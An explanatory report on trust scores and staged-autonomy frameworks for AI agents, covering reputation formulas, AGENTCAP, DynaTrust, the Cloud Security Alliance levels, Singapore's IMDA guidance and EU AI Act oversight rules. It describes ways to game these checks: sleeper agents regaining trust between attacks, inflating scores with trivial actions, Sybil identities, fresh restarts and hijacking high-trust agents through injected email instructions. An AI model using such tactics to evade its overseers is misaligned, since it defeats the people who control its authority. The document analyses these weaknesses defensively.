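A credential shows the supplier who operates the purchasing agent and how much it may spend, but not how well it has done its work so far. A trust score is a number calculated from the agent's record of past work. A company or its software uses the score to widen or narrow the agent's authority. Researchers worked out most of the mathematics around 2000 for online auctions and file-sharing networks, where strangers had to deal with each other. In 2026, several groups adapted it to AI agents.

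### From a record to a number

The obvious trust score, the share of an agent's actions that went well, ignores how many actions the agent has taken. An agent with one success in one attempt scores 1, the same as an agent with 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) avoids this problem using standard statistics.

Suppose the agent handles each order properly with some fixed probability p that nobody knows, and that before seeing any orders the manager considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given p, the chance of a particular record of s successes and f failures is p^s × (1 − p)^f. By Bayes' rule, the same expression shows how plausible each value of p is once the manager has seen the record. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, and its average is the score:

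```
score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)
```

Every agent in effect starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a new agent scores 0.5, an agent with one success and no failures scores 0.67, and an agent with seven successes and one failure scores 0.8.

After 50 clean orders, the purchasing agent scores 51/52, or 0.981. If the next order goes wrong, it scores 51/53, or 0.962. A manager would barely notice the difference, although the failure may have lost the company a week's production. Designers often give failures more weight. If this failure counts as ten, the score drops to 51/62, or 0.823. The factor of ten is a policy choice, and a score that uses it no longer estimates the chance that the next order will go well.

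Agents also change, so old results may mislead. Jøsang and Ismail handle this by multiplying all the old counts by a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, a failure's weight falls to 0.35 after ten more orders. The drawback is that a score that reacts quickly to recent changes can't also reflect years of good work. At 0.9, the counts can never add up to more than ten, so even an agent that never fails cannot score above 11/12, or 0.917.

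### Whose reports count

A supplier that has never dealt with the purchasing agent has to rely on reports from others. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report by the reputation of whoever made it, then add the results. Under their formula, a good report counts as 0.625 of a success if the rater has received five good reports and no bad ones, and as zero if the rater has no record.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, extend this idea to a whole network. They were concerned with file sharing, where some computers send out corrupted files. Applied to agents, their method works like this:

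1. Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with each partner from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its opinions add up to 1. No agent can then gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. To judge a stranger, it asks its partners and weights each answer by its trust in that partner. If the purchasing agent places 0.7 of its trust in agent A and 0.3 in agent B, and they place 0.5 and 0.1 of theirs in a shipping agent, the shipping agent gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.
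4. It then asks its partners' partners, and so on. After enough rounds, every agent arrives at the same list of scores.

A ring of cheats who praise only each other could trap trust inside the ring. Kamvar and colleagues' method therefore returns a fixed share of trust in every round to a few participants whom the designers already trust, such as the network's founders. The method depends on these participants. In their simulations without them, a ring of cheats gained a great deal of trust.

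When 40% of the computers in a simulated network belonged to a ring of cheats, about 87% of downloads were bad without trust scores and about 10% with them. Most of that 10% came from honest users' mistakes. In another simulation, cheats did better by sending good files half the time, which raised the share of bad downloads to 28%. In the most efficient scheme, some cheats sent only good files and used the reputation they earned to recommend others that sent only bad ones. They had to upload about 400 good files to get 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each cheat mixed good files with bad.

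EigenTrust scores are also relative. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre. Relative scores are adequate for choosing between suppliers, but they don't help a manager decide whether any of them should handle a $5,000 order.

### Scores designed for AI agents

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, make permissions depend directly on a trust score. Their software checks every tool call an agent proposes and issues a short-lived permission if the call meets seven conditions. One is that the agent's trust score is high enough. Others are that the agent's stated purpose is on an approved list and that sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come solely from untrusted text the agent has read.

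The score t starts at 0.8 by default. After a normal action, it rises to t + r(1 − t). With r = 0.01, this closes 1% of the gap between t and 1. After an anomaly, it falls to t(1 − d). With d = 0.3, this lowers the score by 30%, so three anomalies in a row reduce a new agent's score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second anomaly, the agent can no longer change anything. After the third, the software revokes all its permissions and isolates it.

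Recovery takes much longer, because each clean action closes only 1% of the gap between an agent's score and 1. An agent at 0.56 needs 79 clean actions to get back to 0.8, since 79 is the smallest n for which 0.44 × 0.99^n is at most 0.2. The sample banking policy allows payments only at 0.8 or above, so a new agent can make payments with no record, but after a single anomaly it can't make another until it has completed 79 clean actions. However, the update rule counts balance checks the same as payments, so an agent could regain the ability to make payments within minutes by checking a balance 79 times.

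Refused requests also count as anomalies. The sample policy requires the agent to check the balance before it pays, so a new agent that gets the order wrong three times in a row is isolated. The same could happen to an agent that reads three malicious emails, even if the software blocks every payment the agent attempts as a result. Isolating an agent under attack is sensible, but it gives attackers an easy way to put a competitor's agent out of service.

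A score of 0.8 does not mean "80% reliable". Leaving isolation aside, an agent with one anomaly in every 50 actions would have an average score of about 0.62 in the long run, even though 98% of its actions were fine.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacks on agents that use tools. The share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. These results are for all seven conditions together, and most of the benefit may come from the check on where payment details come from. The separate test of the score was much more limited. Across 23 combinations of settings, the software isolated a misbehaving agent after one to ten anomalies, and it never blocked the one legitimate request in each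 trial.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, apply the beta score to teams of agents that write software together. They want to catch *sleeper agents*, which behave well until some trigger appears and then slip in malicious instructions or code. A small model screens each message between agents. If it has doubts, a jury of other agents votes, and each vote counts in proportion to the juror's own trust score and stated confidence. The verdict then updates the sender's record:

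```
after a safe action:     α increases by w
after an unsafe action:  β increases by w × Ψ
score = α / (α + β)
```

Here w is larger for more critical tasks, and Ψ is a penalty much greater than 1, like the factor of ten in the purchasing example. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system disconnects it and starts a replacement with the same role and an empty memory.

Averaged over four agent frameworks and five language models, DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of malicious actions and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A stricter version that isolated an agent after its first failed check blocked 94.8% but flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. Teams using the stricter version completed only 66.5% of their ordinary work, compared with 84.9% with DynaTrust and 85.4% with no defence. The trust history helped, at least against these attacks. A version that kept the screening and the jury but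 dropped the history blocked between 75% and 88% of malicious actions, depending on the framework and model, while the full system blocked between 85% and 99%.

Letting agents regain trust through good behaviour can also help an attacker. In a case study of 100 turns, a sleeper agent attacked several times, including at turns 7 and 34, and regained some trust by behaving well in between. The system did not isolate it until turn 69. Li and colleagues present this as tolerance of occasional errors, which is reasonable if the errors do little harm. If each attack could install a backdoor in a company's software, turn 69 is far too late.

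*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that is more cautious with small samples. When two agents write contradictory facts to a shared memory, the system chooses which to believe by combining how recent each claim is, how good the evidence is and how often the agent has been right before. It ignores the agent's stated confidence, which DynaTrust's jury relies on, because an agent can simply claim to be certain.

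For high-stakes decisions, the system uses the lower end of a *Wilson interval*, a standard range for the true success rate given the sample. With p as the observed share of correct answers, n as the number of answers and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formula is:

```
         p + z²/2n − z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
score = ------------------------------------------
                        1 + z²/n
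```

An agent with 19 correct answers out of 20 scores 0.76, and one with 190 out of 200 scores 0.91. Both were right 95% of the time, but there is ten times as much evidence about the second.

Trust also drifts back toward 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so an agent at 0.90 that does nothing for a month falls to 0.70. An agent at 0.10 rises to 0.30 after one idle month and 0.40 after two. This is reasonable for estimating whether a claim is true, since old evidence becomes less informative, but it is less suitable for permissions, because an agent that has cheated can raise its score by waiting.

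In a synthetic test by Jlassi and colleagues, learning how reliable each agent was improved the results. With trust fixed at 0.5 for every agent, the system decided 33% of the cases, and 15.5% of those decisions replaced or rejected a correct fact. With learned trust, it decided 58% of the cases, and the error rate fell to 12.7%. In their test on real questions, they kept trust at 0.5 throughout, so the improvement they found there did not come from learned trust scores.

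Some trust scores rate the components that agents use, such as third-party "skills", the add-ons that let an agent search the web or query a database. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed in the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) scores skills and multiplies trust along each chain of dependencies, so low trust in one component lowers the score of every skill that relies on it. If three components in a chain each pass on 0.9 of the trust, about 0.73 remains.

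The rules for scoring agents give very different results for the same record. The table applies four of them to an agent with 50 clean actions. DynaTrust uses the same kind of rule as the second row, but its penalty can be a number other than ten. The last column uses 0.3 because AGENTCAP and DynaTrust isolate an agent whose trust score falls below it.

| Rule | New agent | After 50 clean actions | After one failure | Clean actions to regain the earlier score | Failures in a row, after 50 clean actions, to fall below 0.3 |
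|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 51 | 119 |
| Beta score, failures count tenfold | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 510 | 12 |
| AGENTCAP with its defaults | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 116 | 4 |
| Wilson lower bound, no decay | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 25 | 83 |

The last column matters most for security. Under the beta score, a long clean record lets an agent fail many times before it loses trust. Even with the tenfold penalty, an agent with 500 clean actions could fail 116 times in a row without falling below 0.3. Under AGENTCAP, no agent can fail more than three times in a row and stay above that level, however long its record, because the score never exceeds 1 and each anomaly removes a fixed share. AGENTCAP's rule is therefore a poor estimate of reliability but much better at flagging an agent that starts to fail.

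### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the purchasing agent has completed n orders without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley described in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule for surgeons. If none of n patients has had a complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is no more than about 3/n.

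An agent with fifty clean orders could therefore still have a failure rate of 6%, even though its beta score is 0.981. To support a claim that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 orders, the company would need about 30,000 clean orders in a row.

Even this assumes that someone notices every failure. If the manager's weekly skim catches only one bad order in ten, the limit on the true failure rate is ten times higher, so 300 orders with no known problems are compatible with a failure rate of 10%. The manager would probably learn more by thoroughly checking a random sample of orders than by skimming all of them.

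The rule also requires independent trials. Three hundred orders for the same brake cable from the same supplier are closer to one test repeated 300 times than to 300 different tests. Running a thousand copies of the agent for a day produces many trials, but they aren't fully independent, because copies of one model tend to fail together.

When the vendor replaces the agent's model, the old results describe a system that has since changed. None of the formulas detects this, and a forgetting factor adjusts the score only after the new model has made some mistakes. The company could reset the score, which throws away evidence that may still be relevant, or keep the record but give it less weight. If it counts 190 correct out of 200 as 38 out of 40, the Wilson score drops from 0.91 to 0.83, and can rise again as the agent produces correct results under the new model. The company can only guess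 how much weight to keep unless it has tested both versions on the same tasks.

A new kind of task raises much the same problem. Jlassi and colleagues keep a separate score for each domain, so an agent that has earned trust in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine. This is the right default, but someone has to decide where one domain ends and another begins. Brake cables and bicycle frames, for example, might count as one domain for checking prices but as two for negotiating contracts.

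Averages also hide rare disasters. An agent might save the manufacturer $20 on each of 999 orders and then lose $100,000 on the next. Its beta score would be 0.998, even though the company would be about $80,000 worse off than if it had never used the agent. Kamvar and colleagues describe a similar attack on file sharing, in which one of every hundred files a computer sends is a virus and the rest are genuine. They say that EigenTrust doesn't address this attack.

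### Cheating the score

So far, this section has considered only agents that are unreliable. Scoring trust is harder when the agent's operator, an outsider or conceivably the agent itself is trying to exploit the score.

The simplest way to exploit a trust score is to behave well while little is at stake and cheat once the stakes are high. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through one large fraud.

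One proposal is to weight each report by the value of the transaction. Suppose a $5,000 order counts as one full success. An $80 order then counts as 0.016, and 50 clean ones add up to 0.8. This gives a score of 1.8/2.8, or 0.64, compared with 0.98 without weighting. An agent that has only bought brake cables no longer looks ready to buy frames. The weakness is that someone has to know the stakes in advance. An order has a price, but an email that leaks one supplier's confidential quote to another looks like any other email.

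An agent with a good record can also cause harm without planning to. If a fraudster takes control of an agent by hiding instructions in a supplier's email, the fraudster can also exploit the trust that comes with its score, so the agent with the highest score is the best target. Past behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent will respond to such an attack unless it has faced similar ones before.

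Weighting can't prevent the last fraud, since the score changes only afterwards. A cap on exposure, meaning the most the agent could cost the company before being stopped, limits the damage. AGENTCAP's sample payment permission covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds, however high the agent's score is. A cap can also make cheating unprofitable. An operator who expects to earn another $4,800 from honest work would lose money by stealing $3,000, as long as the operator would get caught and could not come back under another name.

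An agent can often return easily under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a game in which strangers repeatedly meet in pairs. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players can punish a known cheat at the next meeting. If players can change names freely, a cheat can earn 2, pick a new name and meet the next victim as a newcomer.

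When people can change names freely, cooperation can survive if everyone agrees to stop cooperating for good after anyone cheats once, but a single mistake would then end it. Friedman and Resnick prove that, once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have built up a record. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because other people can change their names.

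An agent that can return under a new identity has reason to abandon any trust score below a newcomer's. In AGENTCAP, an agent at 0.56 needs 79 clean actions to return to 0.8, but a new agent starts at 0.8. This hardly matters inside one company, where staff control the identities, but the same default would be a serious flaw in an open marketplace. EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero, so nobody gains by starting again. Because honest newcomers would then never be selected, the system gives participants with zero trust a 10% chance of selection.

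DynaTrust's design has a similar problem. When it isolated the sleeper agent at turn 69, the replacement reached a trust score of about 0.95 almost at once. A fresh start is justified if the fault was in the old agent's memory, but if it was in the model that both agents share, the replacement has the same flaw and a high trust score.

Friedman and Resnick consider two remedies. One is an entry fee, which makes abandoning a name expensive but also keeps out honest people who can't afford it. The other is an identifier that an issuer gives each person only once per community and that need not reveal who the person is. For agents, it would make sense to issue these identifiers to operators, since an operator can create as many agents as it likes.

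An attacker can also create many identities instead of replacing one. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this attack and showed how hard it is to prevent. Suppose an agent has two successes and eight failures, which give it a beta score of 0.25. If its operator creates 100 false customers who each report a success, the score rises to 0.92. Discounting reports from raters with no record helps at first, but the false customers can build up records by giving each other good reports.

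One could try to make every identity prove that it has its own resources, for instance by solving a computational puzzle. Douceur proves four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants.
- Unless everyone solves their puzzles at the same time, one attacker can solve them one after another and create any number of identities.
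- If existing members can vouch for new ones, a group of attackers large enough to supply the required vouchers can admit any number of false members.
- Unless all members run their tests at the same time, even a weak attacker can gain several identities. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it can get 20.

Douceur concludes that large systems can't realistically rule out these attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities. The authority might be a certificate issuer or, less obviously, the organisation that allocates internet addresses. Kamvar and colleagues proposed a simpler obstacle, requiring each new member to read distorted text from an image. That was a suitable test in 2003, but today's AI agents can read such text themselves. Requiring a refundable deposit or a credential tied to a registered company would make it harder to create many identities,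 although companies are also fairly cheap to register in many places.

A reputation system still needs the identity checks that certificates provide. If anyone can freely create new raters, a more sophisticated formula won't make the score reliable.

### Who tested these designs

Most of the reported tests are simulations or benchmarks run by the people who designed the scores. Kamvar and colleagues simulated both the network and the attackers. Li and colleagues chose the attacks, the mixture of tasks and the settings of their own system. Such tests are normal for new methods and can show that a rule works as intended, but not how it performs against someone who has studied it and wants to beat it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave the study of attackers who adapt to their system to future work.

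The share of tasks that are malicious affects how often an alarm is correct. Li and colleagues used one malicious sample for every five harmless ones. At that rate, if a system catches 92.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 2.2% of harmless tasks, about nine in ten of its alarms are correct. If only one action in 1,000 were malicious, which may still be high for an ordinary company, the same system would raise about 24 false alarms for each attack it caught. If false alarms kept lowering trust scores, agents that had done nothing wrong would lose authority, and staff would probably learn to ignore the scores.

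The tests also used benchmarks in which someone had already labelled each action as safe or unsafe. A company has to label its agents' actions itself, often weeks later, and some are never labelled. Its trust scores can be no more accurate than those labels. None of the tests involved a company that adjusted agents' authority according to their scores, so they don't show whether doing so would lose less money than setting fixed limits.

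A trust score is a better reason to reduce an agent's authority than to extend it. One serious failure is good evidence that something is wrong, and a false alarm usually just causes a delay. Fifty successes are weak evidence that an agent can handle a larger job, where a mistake may do serious damage. A company that wants to give an agent more freedom therefore needs something besides the score, such as tests on the new task or a person who reviews its first attempts.

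## Frameworks in which agents earn autonomy under human oversight

A company that wants to give an agent more freedom usually starts small and has a person check the work. Since late 2025, security bodies, governments and researchers have published frameworks that turn this practice into stages, tests and rules. The frameworks show what experienced people recommend, but they are weak evidence of what works because none includes a comparison of companies that did and did not follow it.

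### Five questions and four levels

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) has the most detailed rules for promoting an agent. Its author, Josh Woodruff, runs MassiveScale.AI, a company that sells training and help with implementing it, although the specification itself is free to use. It applies zero trust to agents, and a company that follows it must be able to answer five questions about each one. For the purchasing agent, the answers might be:

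- "Who are you?" The agent has its own identifier and credentials, a named owner and a written purpose.
- "What are you doing?" Logs record every action, and software compares them with the agent's usual pattern.
- "What are you eating? What are you serving?" Filters check suppliers' emails for hidden instructions and outgoing messages for confidential data.
- "Where can you go?" The agent can reach only approved suppliers, with limits on each order, on orders per hour and on total spending.
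- "What if you go rogue?" Staff can stop the agent in under a second, end its sessions and undo its actions where possible.

The framework then sets out four levels of autonomy. To move up a level, an agent must pass five gates: performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off. Every move requires a clean record at the current level, some measured benefit, and approval from the agent's technical and business owners. The last column lists the main further requirements.

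| Level | What the agent may do | The purchasing agent at this level | Further requirements for promotion to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read, analyse and report | Compares prices and flags late deliveries | None |
| Junior | Recommend, and act only after approval | Prepares orders for the manager to approve | 2 weeks as Intern; vulnerability assessment |
| Senior | Act within set limits and notify people | Places orders up to $5,000 and notifies the manager of each | 4 weeks as Junior; accuracy above 95%; penetration test; security team's approval |
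| Principal | Act alone within a domain and escalate unusual cases | Runs all parts buying | 8 weeks as Senior; accuracy above 99%; adversarial testing; risk committee's approval |

### The purchasing agent moves up and down

The manufacturer originally let its agent place orders of up to $5,000 from the first day, while the manager skimmed a weekly list. Under the framework, that arrangement falls between the Senior and Principal levels, and the agent would have needed at least six weeks of supervised work to reach that point.

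Suppose the company starts again and the agent handles 50 orders a week. For two weeks it only reads catalogues and emails and reports what it would buy. For the next four weeks it prepares 200 orders, and its approval rate stays above 95% only if the manager rejects no more than nine. It then places orders itself for eight weeks and sends the manager a notice each time. No more than three of these 400 orders can be wrong. The agent takes over all parts buying in week 15 at the earliest, and then contacts the manager only about unusual cases. It can also ask for a temporary increase in its authority.

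In week 20, the agent orders $30,000 of frames in the wrong size, and assembly stops for two days. Any significant incident triggers automatic demotion from the Principal level, but the Cloud Security Alliance's post doesn't define "significant" or specify how many levels the agent drops. Moving it down to Senior would restore the $5,000 limit. But if the agent has been misreading size charts, its small orders will be wrong too, and the manager should go back to approving all of them. If the error was in the supplier's catalogue, demotion achieves very little. The framework does require staff to find the cause and verify the fix before the agent can be promoted again.

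### What the gates measure

The framework's table of criteria requires accuracy above 95% for promotion to Senior. Its description of the Junior level instead requires people to accept more than 95% of the agent's recommendations. Acceptance matches accuracy only if the approver catches every mistake and rejects nothing else. If the manager never rejects a good order, the relation is:

```
acceptance rate = 1 − (error rate × share of errors the manager catches)
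```

An agent that gets 10% of its orders wrong has a 96% acceptance rate and earns promotion from Junior if its manager catches four in ten mistakes. With a manager who catches nine in ten, the agent's acceptance rate falls to 91% and it stays at Junior.

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) draws the opposite lesson from such figures. It advises companies to track how often people reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It also suggests timing the reviews, since very quick ones may mean that the reviewer is tired or trusts the agent too much. A 4% rejection rate that could earn an agent more autonomy under the previous framework could therefore lead to an audit of the manager under IMDA's.

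To find out which is justified, the company could mix 20 deliberately wrong orders into the manager's queue and block them from going out. If the manager catches eight, the catch rate is about 40%, and a 4% rejection rate on the real orders suggests an error rate of around 10%. The estimate is rough because 20 is a small sample, but it is better than assuming that the manager catches everything.

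The incident gate is flawed in a different way because it counts weeks and ignores how many actions the agent took. By the rule of three, an agent with no critical incidents in 200 actions could still have a rate as high as 1.5% per action, at 95% confidence. With 200,000 actions, that limit falls to 0.0015%. The limit per week is the same for both agents. Either could average three critical incidents every eight weeks, or about 20 a year, and still have a 5% chance of eight weeks without one. To be 95% confident that an agent will average no more than one critical incident a year, the company would need three years without one.

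Waiting still has some value, because an afternoon of testing won't include a real month-end rush or a supplier's sudden price rise, and some mistakes take time to appear. If frames take ten weeks to arrive, eight weeks is too short to learn whether a frame order was right. A sensible gate would require both a minimum period and a minimum number of varied actions.

The security gate requires adversarial tests only before promotion to Principal, which is too late because a Senior agent already acts on suppliers' emails without approval. Penetration tests at the Senior gate may cover some of the same attacks, and the framework's core controls include detecting injected instructions. Even so, a company whose agent reads outside text should run adversarial tests before letting it act without approval. The business-value gate measures whether the agent is worth keeping, which doesn't show whether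 it is safe to leave unsupervised.

The framework's only example from practice is a healthcare IT team that introduced an agent after an automated workflow with too many privileges nearly caused an incident. The agent observed for two weeks and then recommended fixes for four weeks, and people approved more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't name the team or give the number of recommendations, so outsiders can't check the story. The story ends while people are still approving every action, so it provides no evidence about Senior or Principal agents.

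### Rating actions as well as agents

A single autonomy level for each agent is imprecise, because one agent's tasks can differ greatly in risk. Dayos, a Singapore automation company and one of IMDA's case studies, sets autonomy by type of action instead. It scored each kind of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent resets passwords and handles access requests without an engineer (60% of requests). It diagnoses failed connections but waits for an engineer to approve the fix (30%), and it never handles production deployments or security changes (10%).

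These ratings need care. Dayos classes its 60% as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back doesn't take back any files the impostor has copied.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, want permission to depend on the agent's situation at that moment. An agent's permissions usually stay fixed during a session, while its trustworthiness changes with what it has just read. Shi and colleagues call this the trust-authorization mismatch. Their remedy is to calculate a ratio before each action:

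```
ratio = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) / risk of the action
```

Trust in the information depends on where it came from, how certain the model is and how consistently it reaches the same conclusion. Trust in the plan depends on the tools involved and the data they may return. Risk is the highest of three scores, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the damage could spread. The agent acts if the ratio of trust to risk is high, asks a person if it is moderate, and stops if it is low.

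Suppose the agent may act on a score of 1.2 or above, must stop below 1.0, and sends anything in between to the manager. Neither the scores nor the thresholds depend on the agent's rank. With invented but plausible values, an $80 order from a known catalogue scores 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 2.7 and goes ahead. A $4,000 frame order from the same catalogue has a risk of 0.75, so it scores 1.08 and goes to the manager. A change to a supplier's bank details that arrived by email scores 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.4, and the software refuses it.

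The difficulty is where the scores come from. Shi and colleagues apply the ratio to a December 2025 incident in which the Doubao AI phone's agent reportedly got users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen by tapping the screen faster than a human could to grab tickets. They give the tapping a trust score of 0.2 and the action a risk of 0.9, so the ratio is 0.2, below the threshold of 1.2. But at that risk, even perfect trust would give a ratio of only 1.11, so the agent could not have acted alone at any tapping speed. The example therefore doesn't test whether the trust scores help.

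Shi and colleagues also prove a limit on testing agents in advance. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given agent would ever attempt a forbidden action. One could then build an agent that runs some other program and attempts the forbidden action only if that program finishes. The checker's verdict would reveal whether the program ever finishes, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can decide this. So no promotion gate can certify every possible agent. Shi and colleagues also conclude that fixed access controls cannot govern agents, which goes too far. A supplier's system can refuse orders above $5,000 without predicting what the agent will attempt. Their point does hold for harm within the limit, such as an order for $4,900 of brake cables that nobody needs.

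Most defences in the surveyed research concern what agents read and plan, and few concern the moment when software grants permission. AGENTCAP, which checks every proposed tool call, has since filled part of that gap.

When the purchasing agent meets a supplier for the first time, neither has a level that the other recognises. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare six other bases for trust between agents and find that none is sufficient alone.

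| Basis of trust | What the supplier could ask for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential from an issuer it trusts | The agent's conduct since the issuer signed it |
| Claim | The agent's own description of its abilities | Whether the description is true |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of who authorised the order or which code ran | Whether the order makes sense |
| Stake | A deposit that the operator forfeits for misconduct | Misconduct that nobody detects, or that pays more than the deposit |
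| Reputation | Ratings from earlier partners | False ratings, and a first large fraud |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Harm within those limits |

In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google, PayPal and others introduced in 2025, a signed mandate records what the user authorised. A merchant can use it to confirm that the agent had permission to buy, but not that the agent understood what the user needed.

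Hu and Rong propose four tiers of requirements, depending on the stakes. An agent's own description is enough for asking about prices. Small, reversible orders require a signed authorisation and perhaps a small refundable deposit. Larger orders need fresh proof for each transaction and insurance that matches the worst possible loss, and life-critical actions also need human control and several independent approvals. They would let reputation affect which agents a buyer considers first but never replace the proof. This suits strangers better than promoting agents step by step, because an operator can't use a good record to commit one large fraud. It is also expensive, and large deposits favour rich operators. Hu and Rong compare designs on paper and don't test whether the combination works.

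The three-pillar model in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also grants autonomy in stages, and adds rules for individual actions. For an agent to gain more autonomy, people must be able to see what it does (transparency), records must tie each decision to a person or an agent (accountability), and people must oversee risky steps (trustworthiness). Agents progress from assisting people to collaborating with them, then to working under supervision, and finally to "full autonomy with human governance".

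A later version, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, renames the last stage "governed autonomy" and adds a format for writing rules. Breaking a hard rule always blocks the action or sends it to a person. Breaking a soft rule raises a warning, which the software may weigh together with a language model's reading of the context. A payment above a set amount would trigger a hard rule, even if the purchasing agent had a good record. The rules need careful drafting. In the table of sample rules, the software blocks any attempt to read credential files, but in the sample code a person can approve the attempt, so protecting the credentials depends on that person's alertness.

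Neither version sets numerical thresholds for moving between stages. This avoids the false precision of a cutoff such as 95% but gives managers little guidance on when to promote an agent. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives.

### Forms of human oversight

*Approval* means that a person decides before the agent acts. It can prevent a single bad order, but someone has to review each action. IMDA recommends it for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, with short requests that make the risk clear. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted. A manager who reads only the agent's explanation may therefore approve a bad order because the explanation sounds convincing.

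How long an approval lasts also matters. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy is another of IMDA's cases. Its permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a command can last for the whole project, so one click may cover hundreds of later actions. CodeBuddy can require a new approval if a later version of a permitted command looks suspicious.

With *notification*, the agent acts and immediately informs someone who has the power to intervene. This works when the person can undo the action in time. If the supplier ships at four o'clock, the manager can cancel a mistaken order until then. But if the agent pays a fraudster, the money may be unrecoverable by the time the manager opens the message.

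*Escalation* means that the agent handles routine cases and passes exceptions to a person, so it works only if the agent recognises the exceptions. An agent deceived by a fraudulent email will treat the fraudulent order as routine. Fixed rules outside the agent are safer, such as a rule that refers every new supplier and every change of bank details to the manager. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is reachable.

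In a *periodic review*, someone examines past actions on a schedule. The review comes too late to stop an individual order, but it can reveal patterns across many orders, such as a slow drift toward one supplier. Every two weeks, a reviewer at Dayos audits a cross-section of what its agent did without an engineer, including the agent's recorded reasoning. The purchasing manager's weekly skim is a much weaker version, because a list of orders leaves out the offers the agent turned down.

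### Law and official guidance

Article 14 of the AI Act is the European Union's main rule on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Under *Article 14*, those people must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, override or reverse it, and safely halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

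These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

The high-risk areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Buying bicycle parts is not among them, so the manufacturer could probably run its purchasing agent without meeting Article 14. An agent that screened the company's job applicants would fall in a high-risk area. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that the Act doesn't explicitly address agents, and some of its terms fit them awkwardly. For example, it is unclear whether the purchasing agent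 is in a "safe state" if someone stops it after it has paid a supplier but before it has confirmed the delivery address.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law puts too much of the burden on providers, because automation bias also comes from a system's design and the setting in which people use it. A provider can use the manual to warn about over-reliance, but the employer decides whether one clerk has to approve 20 actions a day or 400. They also question how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias.

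Singapore has official guidance specifically for agents, a framework from IMDA that advises organisations. The government launched it in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework distinguishes what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how freely it decides, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement. A company can therefore give an agent wide discretion over harmless actions, or let it take serious actions while following a fixed procedure.

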